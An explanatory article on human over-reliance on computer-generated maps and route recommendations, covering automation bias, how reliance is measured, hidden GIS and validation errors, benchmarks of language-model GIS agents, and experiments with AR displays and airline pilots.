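# Over-reliance on computer-generated maps and spatial recommendations

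## What over-reliance on spatial output means and how it is measured

People who plan land use, respond to disasters or choose routes now do much of that work from computer-generated maps, detections and recommendations. Over-reliance means accepting such output when it is wrong and the person could have found that out. For example, during a flood, an analyst in a county emergency office receives an outline of the water that a model has produced from a satellite image. The outline leaves out a flooded street behind a railway embankment. Two people from that street have already phoned the office, and their calls are in the log, but the analyst forwards the outline to the rescue teams, who send their boats elsewhere.

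This is over-reliance because the analyst could have checked the map against the log. If there had been no calls, river gauge or second image to check, passing on a wrong map would have been bad luck. Under-reliance, the opposite mistake, is rejecting correct output in favour of something worse. An analyst misled by last year's outline might reject a correct one this year and sketch the flood from memory, which could also leave a street without a boat.

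### What counts as spatial output, and as an error

Spatial output is anything a computer system produces about places. Much of it reaches the user through a geographic information system (GIS), the software that stores, analyses and maps data tied to locations. What counts as an error depends on the type of output. A route or a recommended site, such as for a shelter or a warehouse, is usually considered wrong if a clearly better choice existed. Software that detects objects in imagery, such as damaged roofs, makes errors on individual objects, by marking a sound roof or missing a collapsed one. A modelled surface gives a value, such as flood depth, for every point on the ground. These values are nearly always slightly off, so a researcher has to set a tolerance before calling any of them wrong. Errors are least predictable in maps and analyses produced by a language model or an image generator,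 because they may be in a place name, a border, the underlying data or a line of code that the reader never sees. Researchers check all these types of output against ground truth, which is what is actually at a place, as established by a survey or another trusted source.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available information, even information that contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, cites the formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong output, as when a driver follows the route onto a farm track, past a sign saying it is closed. An omission error is failing to act because the system flagged nothing, as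 with the missing street in the flood.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A technician who inspects one damage detection in two hundred is complacent if one in ten is wrong and rescue crews depend on the result. Checking that rarely is sensible for a tourist map that is almost always right. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues connect automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, observes that researchers had mostly studied the two separately and proposes a single model for both.

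Two more terms describe the conditions under which people check outputs. Verification cost is the time and effort needed to find out whether an output is right. Checking for a closed road can take a glance through the windscreen, while checking for a landslide in the next valley can take half a day's drive. Transparency is how much of a system's reasoning, data and uncertainty its interface shows the user. A flood layer that gives the date of the image and marks uncertain edges with a shaded band is more transparent than a plain blue shape.

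Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A small table can show the possible cases, using the example of an ambulance crew given a recommended detour.

| | The crew accepts the detour | The crew rejects the detour |
|---|---|---|
| The detour is right | Appropriate reliance: the road is open and the crew arrives sooner | Under-reliance: the crew takes a slower road for no good reason |
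| The detour is wrong | Over-reliance: the crew drives past a "bridge closed" sign | Appropriate reliance: the crew sees the sign and turns back |

In older work on automation, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance (the lower left cell) "misuse". The table also shows why a warning that only frightens people off a tool is a poor remedy. It helps by moving cases from the lower left to the lower right, but it also does harm by moving cases from the upper left to the upper right.

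### Trust is a different thing

Researchers usually measure trust, which is an attitude, with a questionnaire, and reliance, which is a behaviour, by observing what people accept. A planner may rate their trust in a site-selection tool at two out of seven and still submit its map because the deadline is tomorrow and no other map exists. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance on AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They concluded that subjective ratings such as trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on the advice appropriately, although 20 of the experiments collected some kind of subjective rating. A survey in which most emergency managers say they distrust automated damage maps is therefore weak evidence that they check those maps.

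### From a simple rate to a fair comparison

The basic measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that users accept. The corresponding measure of under-reliance is the share of correct outputs that they reject.

The rate at which people accept a wrong route overstates the effect of a recommendation if some of them would have chosen that route anyway. Suppose that 60 of 100 people accept a wrong route recommended on a screen. Another 100 people get the same map and destination but no recommendation, and 35 of them choose that route, perhaps because it looks shortest. The recommendation then accounts for about 25 percentage points. About 65 in every 100 people would have avoided the route by themselves, and the recommendation drew in about 25 of those 65, assuming that it put nobody off. With 100 people in each group, a conventional 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from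 roughly 12 to 38 points. With only 20 in each group, the same percentages would be compatible with no effect.

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka used this kind of comparison to measure omission errors in a simulated flight task. Of the six events that a monitoring aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. She gave no unaided figure for commission errors, because people without the aid received no directives to follow. That reasoning works for a prompt to press a button but not for maps, because people without any help also choose bad routes and misjudge the edges of floods. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software alerts about drug orders, shows that a control group without the aid can be used to measure both kinds of error.

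The effect of correct output also matters. Suppose 90 of 100 aided people take the recommended route when it is right, while 70 of 100 unaided people find it themselves. The aid then gains 20 percentage points on right routes and loses 25 on wrong ones, so it improves the average choice if it is right more than about 56 per cent of the time. Skitka's aided students also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses to 100 events, compared with 83.68 for unaided students. But these averages treat all mistakes as equally serious, which is a bad assumption when most wrong routes waste ten minutes and one leads into a river.

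### When each person is their own baseline

Many experiments dispense with a second group. Participants answer alone, then see the output, then answer again. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of this procedure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* describes four outcomes that it can reveal, in a 2025 paper on AI advice and human bias, and they translate easily to a person choosing between two bridges:

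- The person first picks the open bridge, the system recommends the closed one, and the person switches. This is over-reliance.
- The person first picks the open bridge and keeps to it against the system's wrong advice, which is correct self-reliance.
- The person first picks the closed bridge and switches to the open one on the system's advice, which is correct reliance on the AI.
- The person first picks the closed bridge and keeps to it although the system recommends the open one. This is under-reliance, or "incorrect self-reliance" in the paper's vocabulary.

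If a person's first answer matches the output, the procedure cannot show whether they relied on it. Someone who already planned to drive to the closed bridge would have gone there without the computer's advice. Ten of the 22 experiments nevertheless follow an older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. It counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person thought at first. Two studies can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour.

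Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, apply the stricter count to medical images. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI predictions. They measured "negative consultations", in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement, and found a rate of about 7 per cent. This figure is not comparable with the invented 60 per cent above because the two count different things. The procedure also has a limitation, since someone who has already committed to an answer may look at a recommendation quite differently from a driver who sees the highlighted route first.

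When a modelled surface gives numerical values, a common measure of reliance is the weight of advice, (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the user's first estimate, A is the system's value and F is the user's final estimate. A planner who expects half a metre of water at a school, sees 1.5 metres on the model map and settles on 1.2 has a weight of advice of 0.7. If a survey later finds 0.6 metres, the map made the planner's estimate less accurate; if it finds 1.4, the map made it more accurate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists this measure alongside the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer for the system's. Neither measure can identify over-reliance unless someone also checks which of the system's advice was good.

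### How much reliance would be right

Rates of agreement have the same weakness. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with a system that is right two-thirds of the time. If people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy may be as high as 100 per cent or as low as 33.3 per cent, depending on which third of its recommendations they override.

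Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, go further and object to "accept it when right, reject it when wrong" as a definition. They point to experiments in which people with an AI did worse than the AI alone, which looks like under-reliance, although most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, which looks like over-reliance. Their alternative starts from the reliance level

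γ = Pr(a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H),

the probability that the final choice a matches the system's answer y^AI, given that this differs from the person's own answer y^H. They then work out the level that a rational decision-maker would have with the same information. A higher level than that is over-reliance and a lower one is under-reliance.

Suppose an analyst's assessment differs from a damage detector's output on ten buildings, and a rational analyst would accept the detector's output on six. An analyst who accepts it on nine over-relies. One who accepts it on six but chooses them badly has the right level of reliance but still publishes a poor map. Guo and colleagues call the loss from choosing badly "discrimination loss" and separate it from the loss due to relying too much or too little. This distinction is useful because general advice to trust the detector less would help the first analyst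 but do little for the second.

A rational person will also accept some output that turns out wrong, because checking everything takes too much effort. For a single case, the simple definition is still the workable one, provided it keeps the condition that the person could have found the error. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) offers a related test: whether the advice was better or worse than the answer the person would have reached unaided. This applies the no-aid baseline to one person instead of a group.

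### Present AI tools and the evidence available

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned cockpit aids and alarms. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that the bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence for it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants, working on an annotation task, corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. They also warn that researchers have little access to real-use data and few long-term studies. Their examples come from aviation, medicine, writing and annotation, so applying the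 conclusion to maps is an inference, though a reasonable one.

There are several kinds of evidence on maps and routes themselves. Psychological theory can explain why people skip a check and suggest what to test, but it doesn't show how often they skip it. Controlled experiments can measure a rate against a proper baseline, but usually in people with little at stake; 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay participants, and seven simulated the AI. Accident and incident reports show how much harm can follow and sometimes which warnings the person passed, but they don't count the journeys on which the same device was right. Field studies observe professionals doing real work, including when they leave good maps unused, but often have incomplete ground truth and rarely include a group working without the aid. Trials of remedies can establish whether a new screen, a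 course or a review rule reduces the acceptance of wrong output, but they can't distinguish better judgement from plain distrust unless they also include correct output.

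## Why errors in maps are hard to notice and checks are skipped

GIS software stops with an error message when a file is missing or someone misspells a command. It usually keeps running when an analyst measures distance in the wrong unit or joins the wrong table, and the finished map has the same crisp lines and full legend as a correct one. A user who looks only at the map has little chance of catching such a mistake. Trusting the map counts as over-reliance only if the user could have found the error.

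### Errors that leave no visible trace

A flood model may give one house a 55 per cent chance of flooding and the house next door 45 per cent. If the map draws the edge of the flood zone at 50 per cent, the first house is inside the zone and the second is outside it. The calculation may be sound, but the map no longer shows that the two houses face similar risks. In *Situating Trust in Cartography*, a review of why people trust maps, Prestby points out that mapmakers rarely show uncertainty.

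Other errors arise in the calculation. A coordinate reference system expresses positions on the earth as numbers, in degrees for some systems and in metres for others. Suppose an analyst in Boston has data in degrees and asks for everything within 0.01 units of a school. The software draws a zone, called a buffer, that reaches about 1.1 km to the north and south but only 0.8 km to the east and west. On a map plotted in degrees, the buffer looks like a circle. *GeoContra* (Xiao, Xiao and Zhang, 2026), which presents a system for checking GIS code written by language models, lists buffering in degrees among the mistakes that a script can contain and still run normally.

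Another mistake on their list is dropping places with a count of zero. Suppose a city has ten districts and twelve emergency shelters, but four of the districts have no shelter. A common way of joining the shelter table to the district table keeps only the districts with a match. The average comes out at two shelters per district instead of 1.2, and the four districts that most need a shelter disappear from the results. A third mistake is using straight-line distance where travel distance matters, so that a clinic across a river appears to be nearby.

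Small errors like these can do a lot of damage because spatial analyses are long chains of steps. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on GIS tasks, notes that an unnoticed mismatch between coordinate systems introduces errors into every later calculation of distance, area and overlap.

Outdated road data cause a different kind of error, because the map and the code may both work correctly. The route may be right for last year's roads but wrong for today's. Only someone with newer information, such as a driver at the barrier or a clerk with the closure notice, can find the error, because the screen doesn't show it.

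Modelled surfaces have a similar weakness in places without samples. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, explain that a model trained on field samples will return a value for any place that has the necessary input data. Where conditions are unlike those at the sampled sites, the values are typically meaningless, yet they appear on the map in the same smooth gradient as the rest. Meyer and Pebesma want mapmakers to grey out everything beyond the model's "area of applicability", the area where conditions are similar enough to the training data. Without such a mask, errors pass from one map to the next. Several global environmental maps used the same global soil maps as an input, and those soil maps used modelled climate maps, each time as if the values were true.

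### How random cross-validation overstates accuracy

A careful user may look up the accuracy figure in a map's documentation. For machine-learned maps, this figure often comes from cross-validation. The modellers split their samples into, say, ten groups, train the model on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until every group has served as the test. Most modellers form the groups at random. If the samples are clustered and nearby samples resemble each other, this makes the map look more accurate than it is.

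Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, demonstrated this with forest biomass, the weight of the trees per hectare, in central Africa. They had inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries, which they averaged into about 60,000 squares of one kilometre. They then trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables. Random ten-fold cross-validation gave an R² of 0.53, meaning that the model appeared to account for just over half of the variation in biomass. The typical error was 19 per cent. The figure is too good for the following reasons:

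1. Neighbouring squares have similar forest. In these data, the resemblance extends to about 120 km.
2. The inventories form dense clusters, so a square picked at random for testing nearly always has training squares close by.
3. Climate, terrain and satellite readings also change gradually across the landscape, and their combination works almost like an address. Ploton and colleagues could predict a square's coordinates from it to within about 25 km.
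4. The model can therefore score well by returning a value close to that of the neighbouring squares, even if the 36 variables have little to do with biomass.
5. Large parts of the finished map are far from any inventory. There are no neighbours to copy there, and the random test hardly includes such places.

To remove the advantage, Ploton and colleagues divided the squares into 44 geographical clusters and predicted each cluster from the others. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 26 per cent, hardly better than the 27.7 per cent from predicting the average everywhere. They also deleted all training squares within a chosen distance of the test square. R² was 0.50 with no gap, about 0.15 with a gap of 50 km and near zero beyond 100 km. A model that used only the coordinates did about as well as the one with all 36 variables. The usual diagnostic, looking for a spatial pattern in the model's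 errors, showed nothing wrong.

Ploton and colleagues note that two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon show opposite regional patterns in central Africa, even though good validation results were reported for both. Comparing the maps side by side would have been a simpler check, and it would have shown that at least one was badly wrong there.

Global maps are normally based on clustered samples. Meyer and Pebesma found that the data come mostly from Europe and North America, and within those regions from a few heavily studied areas. They add that a single accuracy figure for the whole world hides differences between continents and climate zones, so it is of little use to someone interested in one region.

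The proposed remedy, testing on whole blocks of territory, is disputed. Wadoux and colleagues objected in 2021 that it makes the task harder than the real one and so overstates the error. Both sides agree that the best evidence is a new random sample of the mapped area, but researchers often cannot get one. To try to settle the dispute, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, repeated Wadoux's simulation of forest biomass in the Amazon basin, where they could compare every prediction with a simulated truth, and used four sample layouts. Random testing was suitable when the samples were spread at random but understated the error when they were clustered. Block testing mostly overstated the error, except when the model had to predict a separate region.

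They recommend choosing test groups so that the distances between test and training points match the distances between the mapped area and the samples. This gave reliable estimates for three of the four layouts. For the separate region, the estimates were still too optimistic, because rearranging existing samples can't supply information about conditions that none of them covers.

In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) reweight the existing test points. They estimate the error as Σ wᵢLᵢ, where Lᵢ is the error at test point i and the weights wᵢ make the test points resemble the mapped area in distance from the training samples and in environmental conditions. Suppose that 80 per cent of test points are near a training sample, with an average error of 20, and the rest are remote, with an average error of 60. The plain average is 28, but if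 80 per cent of the map is remote, the weighted average is 52. Reweighting can also lower the estimate, so users can't assume that every published accuracy figure is too optimistic. When Brenning and Suesse mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany, they found that standard cross-validation overstated the error because the measurement sites were unrepresentative.

A planner who reads "R² = 0.53" and accepts the map has checked it to some extent, and calling that over-reliance would be harsh. Asking how far the site is from the nearest sample would be more useful.

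### Language models that carry out GIS work

A language-model agent for GIS takes a request in ordinary words, plans the steps, runs the software and returns a file or map. The user may never see the intermediate steps where the errors described above occur.

Pothuri and colleagues tested six models on 349 tasks adapted from practitioners' questions on the forum GIS Stack Exchange. One task is to find what percentage of the land within 400 metres of each New York census tract is parkland. The reference solutions take 11.7 operations on average. The best agent solved 32.7 per cent of the tasks, judged by comparing its output files with the correct ones. Most models still came close to the right answer, and they were better at getting the shapes right than the numbers or the complete set of rows. A map reader can therefore see outlines that look right without being able to tell that the values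 behind the colours are wrong.

The 32.7 per cent success rate excludes results just outside the permitted tolerance, so the other two-thirds of the outputs are not necessarily dangerous. Claude Fable 5, which generated the reference solutions, was not among the agents tested, and stronger models may do better. The experts who prepared the tasks had marked likely traps in advance, including coordinate mismatches in 244 tasks. These traps predicted failure, and geometry errors and coordinate mismatches were the most damaging.

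Published success rates vary widely, partly because papers define "success" differently. *GISclaw* (2026) reports a rate of 100 per cent for its best model on 50 tasks, but this measures whether tasks ran to completion, and the paper scores the accuracy of the output separately. *GeoNatureAgent Benchmark* (2026), which marks each answer as either right or wrong, reports 60.8 per cent for the best of nine models on 93 environmental tasks. It cites rates of 85 to 97 per cent for two other GIS benchmarks and gives its strict marking as one reason for the gap.

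Neither kind of rate shows how many failures would still give a plausible map. *GeoAgentBench* (2026) provides indirect evidence by scoring the choice of tools separately from the choice of parameters, such as coordinate systems and distance thresholds. The strongest model it tested scored 82 per cent on tools but only 43 per cent on parameters. The right tool with the wrong threshold will often finish running and produce a normal-looking map.

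Xiao and colleagues provide a more direct measure on 7,079 tasks with data from the Boston area. They count a program as spatially correct if it runs and follows a list of geographic rules, for example that travel times can't be negative and that every original district must appear in the output. DeepSeek-V4 passed on 47.6 per cent of tasks and Kimi-K2.5 on 57.7 per cent. With their checking system, which returns any violations to the model for repair, the rates rose to 77.5 and 81.5 per cent. Some of the gain may come from better instructions, because the system also gives the model the rules at the start. And since the same rules decide what counts as correct, the score doesn't reflect errors that no rule covers. Still, an automatic test for negative travel times takes the user almost no effort, unlike most checks on maps.

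### Attention and the look of authority

People often skip checks that would reveal many map errors. One explanation is divided attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both experts and novices monitor automation less when other tasks compete for their attention. The same could happen in an emergency office where staff answer phones while using a flood map, but the evidence comes from other kinds of monitoring. Prestby makes a similar prediction by applying theories of media use to maps, in which overloaded readers fall back on heuristics, or mental shortcuts.

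The second explanation is specific to maps. Cartographers have long claimed that people trust maps more than other kinds of information, and Prestby collects five proposed reasons: maps look authoritative, objective and realistic, people see them everywhere, and they show things that nobody can observe directly. He connects these reasons with known mental shortcuts. Under the authority heuristic, people believe something because an expert seems to have made it. Under the realism heuristic, they believe what they appear to see, and a satellite photograph underneath a flood outline might encourage this. Under the halo effect, one good impression, such as that of precise numbers in a legend, improves people's impression of everything else.

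Prestby describes a 2012 experiment in which Muehlenhaus compared four visual styles and found that participants trusted the scientific, official-looking maps most. Those maps differed from the others in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which feature was responsible. Skarlatidou and colleagues found that people without cartographic training judged online maps largely by superficial cues, such as a logo showing the author's affiliation. Peck and colleagues asked rural residents of Pennsylvania to rank two maps and eight other graphics by usefulness, and just under half changed their rankings after learning the sources. Participants who were more liberal moved a *New York Times* map up and conservative ones moved it down, so a well-known name can also lead people to reject a good map.

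There is less evidence for the general claim. In *Elements of Trust in Maps*, Case, Prestby and Gartner found only one study that compared trust in maps with trust in other media. Its participants rated news stories with maps as more credible than stories with other graphics or text alone, but the differences were not statistically significant. Prestby found no test on maps alone of the idea that maps seem objective because they contain numbers, and relies mainly on studies of charts, including one in which a simple bar chart made a drug advertisement more believable. Another study found that people had more trust in the navigation app they used more often, but they may have used it more because they already trusted it.

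All these studies measured trust, credibility or usefulness, so they don't show whether an official look makes people accept maps that are wrong. This seems likely, particularly now that software can add a scale bar and north arrow to any analysis with a click. Case and colleagues suggest that some users take these features as a sign of a good map, whether or not they suit the projection.

Relying on such signs is sometimes reasonable. Hipps and Nelson (2026) point out in their literature review, *Uncertainty and Trust in Geovisual Analytics with Heuristics in Mind*, that quick decisions based on heuristics are often about as accurate as slower ones. For example, a national mapping agency's logo is evidence of quality if the agency does its job well. It is hard to say how far this holds for interactive maps, because Hipps and Nelson found only three experiments on such maps that covered both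 uncertainty and trust.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also skip a check because they think they have already made one. Suppose a planner studies a satellite image and puts the odds that a field is dry at 3 to 1, and a model gives the same odds from the same image. If the two judgements came from separate evidence and the odds were even to begin with, the combined odds would be 9 to 1, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of error. But if both depend on the same features of the image, their agreement adds nothing and the chance of error is still 25 per cent.

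Treating overlapping evidence as independent is known as correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when it makes a person with an AI less accurate than the person alone. In their model, the person and the AI each have a set of clues about a yes-or-no question. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and τ_H and τ_A measure how informative the person's and the AI's clues are. A person who ignores the overlap adds the two sets of evidence together and gives the AI's a weight β, where β = 1 means taking it at face value. The AI then makes this person less accurate if

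λ > 1 − β/2 and τ_A < τ_H (β + 2λ − 2)/β.

With β = 1 and an overlap of 90 per cent, the AI lowers the person's accuracy if its clues are less than 80 per cent as informative as the person's. For example, if a person is right 84.1 per cent of the time and the AI, with clues half as informative, is right 76.0 per cent of the time, together they are right 83.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, so the false confidence is probably the more serious effect here, because it makes a further check seem unnecessary.

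Kong and colleagues applied the model to data from an experiment with multiple-choice questions, so this explanation, too, comes from research outside mapping. AI help raised accuracy from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent, but participants gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, which doesn't fit a simple account of over-reliance. The data also ruled out the possibility that participants completely ignored the overlap. However, the estimated overlap was only 7 per cent for one AI and 13 per cent for the other, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where a planner and a model use the same image.

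Maps can share evidence in less obvious ways. A planner who compares a vegetation map with a soil map may be reassured that they agree, even though both relied on the same modelled climate data.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether it is a mistake to skip a check depends on what the check would have been worth. A check pays when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the verification cost. Suppose that a site map has a 2 per cent chance of a serious error, that a visit would reveal 80 per cent of such errors, and that preparing the wrong site would waste 200 hours of work. The visit is worth up to 0.02 × 0.8 × 200 = 3.2 hours. A two-hour trip is justified and an eight-hour trip is not.

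Skipping a check is reasonable when errors are rare or do little harm, when the only available check takes too long, or when the check would not find the error. Looking at the finished map for another ten minutes is very unlikely to reveal a faulty table join or a road that closed last week, although the person may feel that they have been careful. Phoning the road authority would be a better use of the time.

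If a GIS agent gets two-thirds of its tasks wrong and each error wastes only ten hours, a check that finds half of the errors saves an average of more than three hours per task, before subtracting the time the check takes. People who judge the chance of an error by how the map looks, or by a second opinion based on the same data, will underestimate it and skip checks they should make.

The rule in this form leaves out false alarms. If a check has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a correct map, and each false alarm wastes 20 hours, the expected loss is 0.98 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.98 hours. This reduces the value of the site visit from 3.2 hours to about 2.2. Inaccurate checks can therefore lead people who relied on maps too much to rely on them too little.

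The rule is a cost-benefit calculation, so it shows when people should check but not when they actually do. To distinguish bias from a reasonable saving of effort, researchers have to vary the error rate, the stakes or the effort of checking and see whether people's checking changes in response. Experiments with mazes do this by varying the effort of checking.

In practice, p is rarely known. An office that never checks its maps can't tell whether 2 per cent of them are wrong or 20 per cent, so checking a few is worthwhile even if the calculation for each single map comes out against it. Also, the person who spends c on a check often doesn't bear the loss L. If an error wastes 200 hours but only five of them are the analyst's own, the analyst has reason to spend about five minutes on a check that is worth 3.2 hours to everyone combined.

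## Experiments on following recommended routes and locations

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, the same wrong advice should mislead them more often on a display that is harder to read. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) compared two displays of a recommended location inside a real two-floor building, about 80 metres on each side. Their 32 participants wore an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view. One display was a flat map, the "minimap", and the other was an "X-ray" view that drew the rooms and targets at full size in their true positions, so that they seemed visible through the walls.

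Liu and colleagues expected the X-ray view to work better because people who see a target in its actual location don't have to work out where it is from a map, and should have more attention left for judging the advice.

Participants had 20 seconds to pick whichever of four coffee machines would provide a coffee soonest. They knew to count one second per metre walked and 15 seconds per person in the queue. A 40-metre walk to a machine with three people waiting takes 40 + 45 = 85 seconds, so a 60-metre walk to a machine with one person waiting is better, at 75 seconds. All four machines were at the same straight-line distance from the participant, so only the walking route and the queue mattered. Participants scored 1 point for picking the best machine, 0 for the worst and 0.5 for either of the other two.

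Participants made eight choices with each display alone and eight with each display plus suggestions from a simulated AI. In each set of eight suggestions, the AI highlighted the best machine five times, an in-between one twice and the worst once, so its score was (5 + 2 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.75. Participants did not know how accurate the AI was and received no feedback after their choices.

The median score on the minimap was 0.88 with or without the AI. In the X-ray view, the AI raised the median from 0.66 to 0.70, but the typical participant would have done better by accepting every suggestion. Compared with unaided choices in the same view, the median X-ray score was 0.20 higher when the AI was right and 0.16 lower when it was wrong. Neither difference was significant on the minimap. Participants were about equally confident in all four conditions, so those using the X-ray view did not seem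 to notice that they were doing worse.

Interviews suggested some reasons. In the X-ray view, the figures in a queue overlapped and were hard to count, and a machine behind a wall looked close even when the route to it was long. Both problems made the AI's suggestions harder to check. Of the 32 participants, 22 said that with the minimap they usually made their own choice first and then compared it with the AI's. With the X-ray view, they often started from the AI's suggestion. Some also found a suggestion more convincing when it appeared as an object in the building.

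The X-ray view's one clear advantage was in helping participants point towards the machine they had chosen. Their median error rate was zero, compared with 8 per cent with the minimap. The X-ray view may therefore be useful for finding a destination that somebody has already chosen well.

### Whether over-reliance was the main problem

Liu and colleagues conclude that the X-ray view led mainly to over-reliance. Over-reliance was possible in the three trials per block with a wrong suggestion. Under-reliance, which they define as rejecting a suggestion and choosing something worse, was possible in the seven where the suggested machine was not the worst one.

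| | Minimap with AI | X-ray view with AI | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, average per block | 0.72 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| As a share of three trials | 24% | 47% | 25% |
| Under-reliance, average per block | 0.84 | 1.63 | 4.25 |
| As a share of seven trials | 12% | 23% | 61% |

The percentages for the X-ray view are slightly too low because Liu and colleagues dropped trials in which time ran out. They dropped 19 of 256 trials with the X-ray view and the AI, and 8 of 256 with the minimap and the AI.

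Their argument rests on the last column. X-ray users over-relied more often than someone choosing at random and under-relied less often. But a random chooser ignores both the queues and the AI, so they turn down most good suggestions. Almost anyone who looks at the display will under-rely less often than that. With both displays, under-reliance was the more common error by count, but over-reliance was about twice as common per opportunity. Switching from the minimap to the X-ray view roughly doubled each error.

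Unaided choices in the same view are a better baseline, because some people would pick the wrongly recommended machine anyway. If the two in-between machines are equally tempting, the expected number of such coincidences per block equals the share of choices in which unaided people miss the best machine. In the X-ray view, unaided people scored 0.66, an average loss of 0.34 points per choice. Each miss loses either half a point or a whole one, so they missed the best machine in 34 to 68 per cent of choices. The expected number of coincidences is therefore 0.34 to 0.68 per block, compared with the 1.41 cases observed. For the minimap, the same calculation gives 0.12 to 0.24, compared with 0.72 observed.

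These figures are rough because they use medians as averages. They suggest that wrong advice led people to make more wrong choices on both displays, about half a choice more per block on the minimap and 0.7 to 1.1 more in the X-ray view. Good advice also had more effect in the X-ray view. Unaided users would have made an estimated 2.4 to 3.4 of the choices that count as under-reliance, compared with 1.63 with the AI.

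The X-ray view increased over-reliance by weakening people's own judgement, which also led them to reject more good suggestions than minimap users did. A warning to trust the AI less would lead people to follow fewer good suggestions as well as fewer bad ones. Showing the length of each queue as a number, which Liu and colleagues propose to test, might reduce both over-reliance and mistaken rejections.

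### When the computer proposes a route first

The X-ray users who started from the AI's suggestion resemble some of the airline pilots whom Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, observed three decades earlier. The 30 pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Their task was to change the route of an airliner after take-off because of bad weather, and each used one of three versions of a planning program:

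- With the sketching version, the pilot built a route point by point on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and flying time.
- With the constraints version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both of these functions and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the pilot opened the case.

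In one of the four cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so its route passed between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. A route further west was better, and the pilots could see the danger on their weather displays. One of ten pilots with the sketching version chose the poor eastern route, compared with three of ten with the constraints version and four of ten with the automatic one. With groups this small, a difference between one and four could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.3).

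The pilots' behavior before choosing is more informative, because Layton and colleagues had asked them to think aloud. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group. Several drew the western route but dropped it after seeing moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of the flight. They went back to the computer's suggestion without considering that the forecast for the eastern storms might be wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

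Layton and colleagues therefore reject "overreliance" as an explanation, if it means blind acceptance. The pilots' choice still counts as over-reliance, since the weather displays showed the danger. But the objection matters for remedies, because telling pilots to consider an alternative would not have helped those who had already considered one. They needed to examine the suggested route as critically as the one they had drawn themselves.

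Drawing a route by hand seems to have encouraged this kind of scrutiny. In another case, the computer's route passed fairly close to the north side of a storm. Nine of ten pilots took it in each of the two groups that could get suggestions. In the sketching group, only two of ten did, and six chose a path further from the storm. The sketchers built their routes leg by leg, which made them zoom in on the edge of the storm, and many wondered aloud whether the storm might move. Both routes were acceptable, so nobody over-relied on the computer, but the program's design affected whether pilots thought about uncertainty.

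Some pilots without suggestions also chose worse routes. In a third case, four of the ten sketchers flew south of a storm into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel. Three in the sketching group had not looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 19 took the better northern side. On the San Antonio flight, one sketcher went around the storms to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed.

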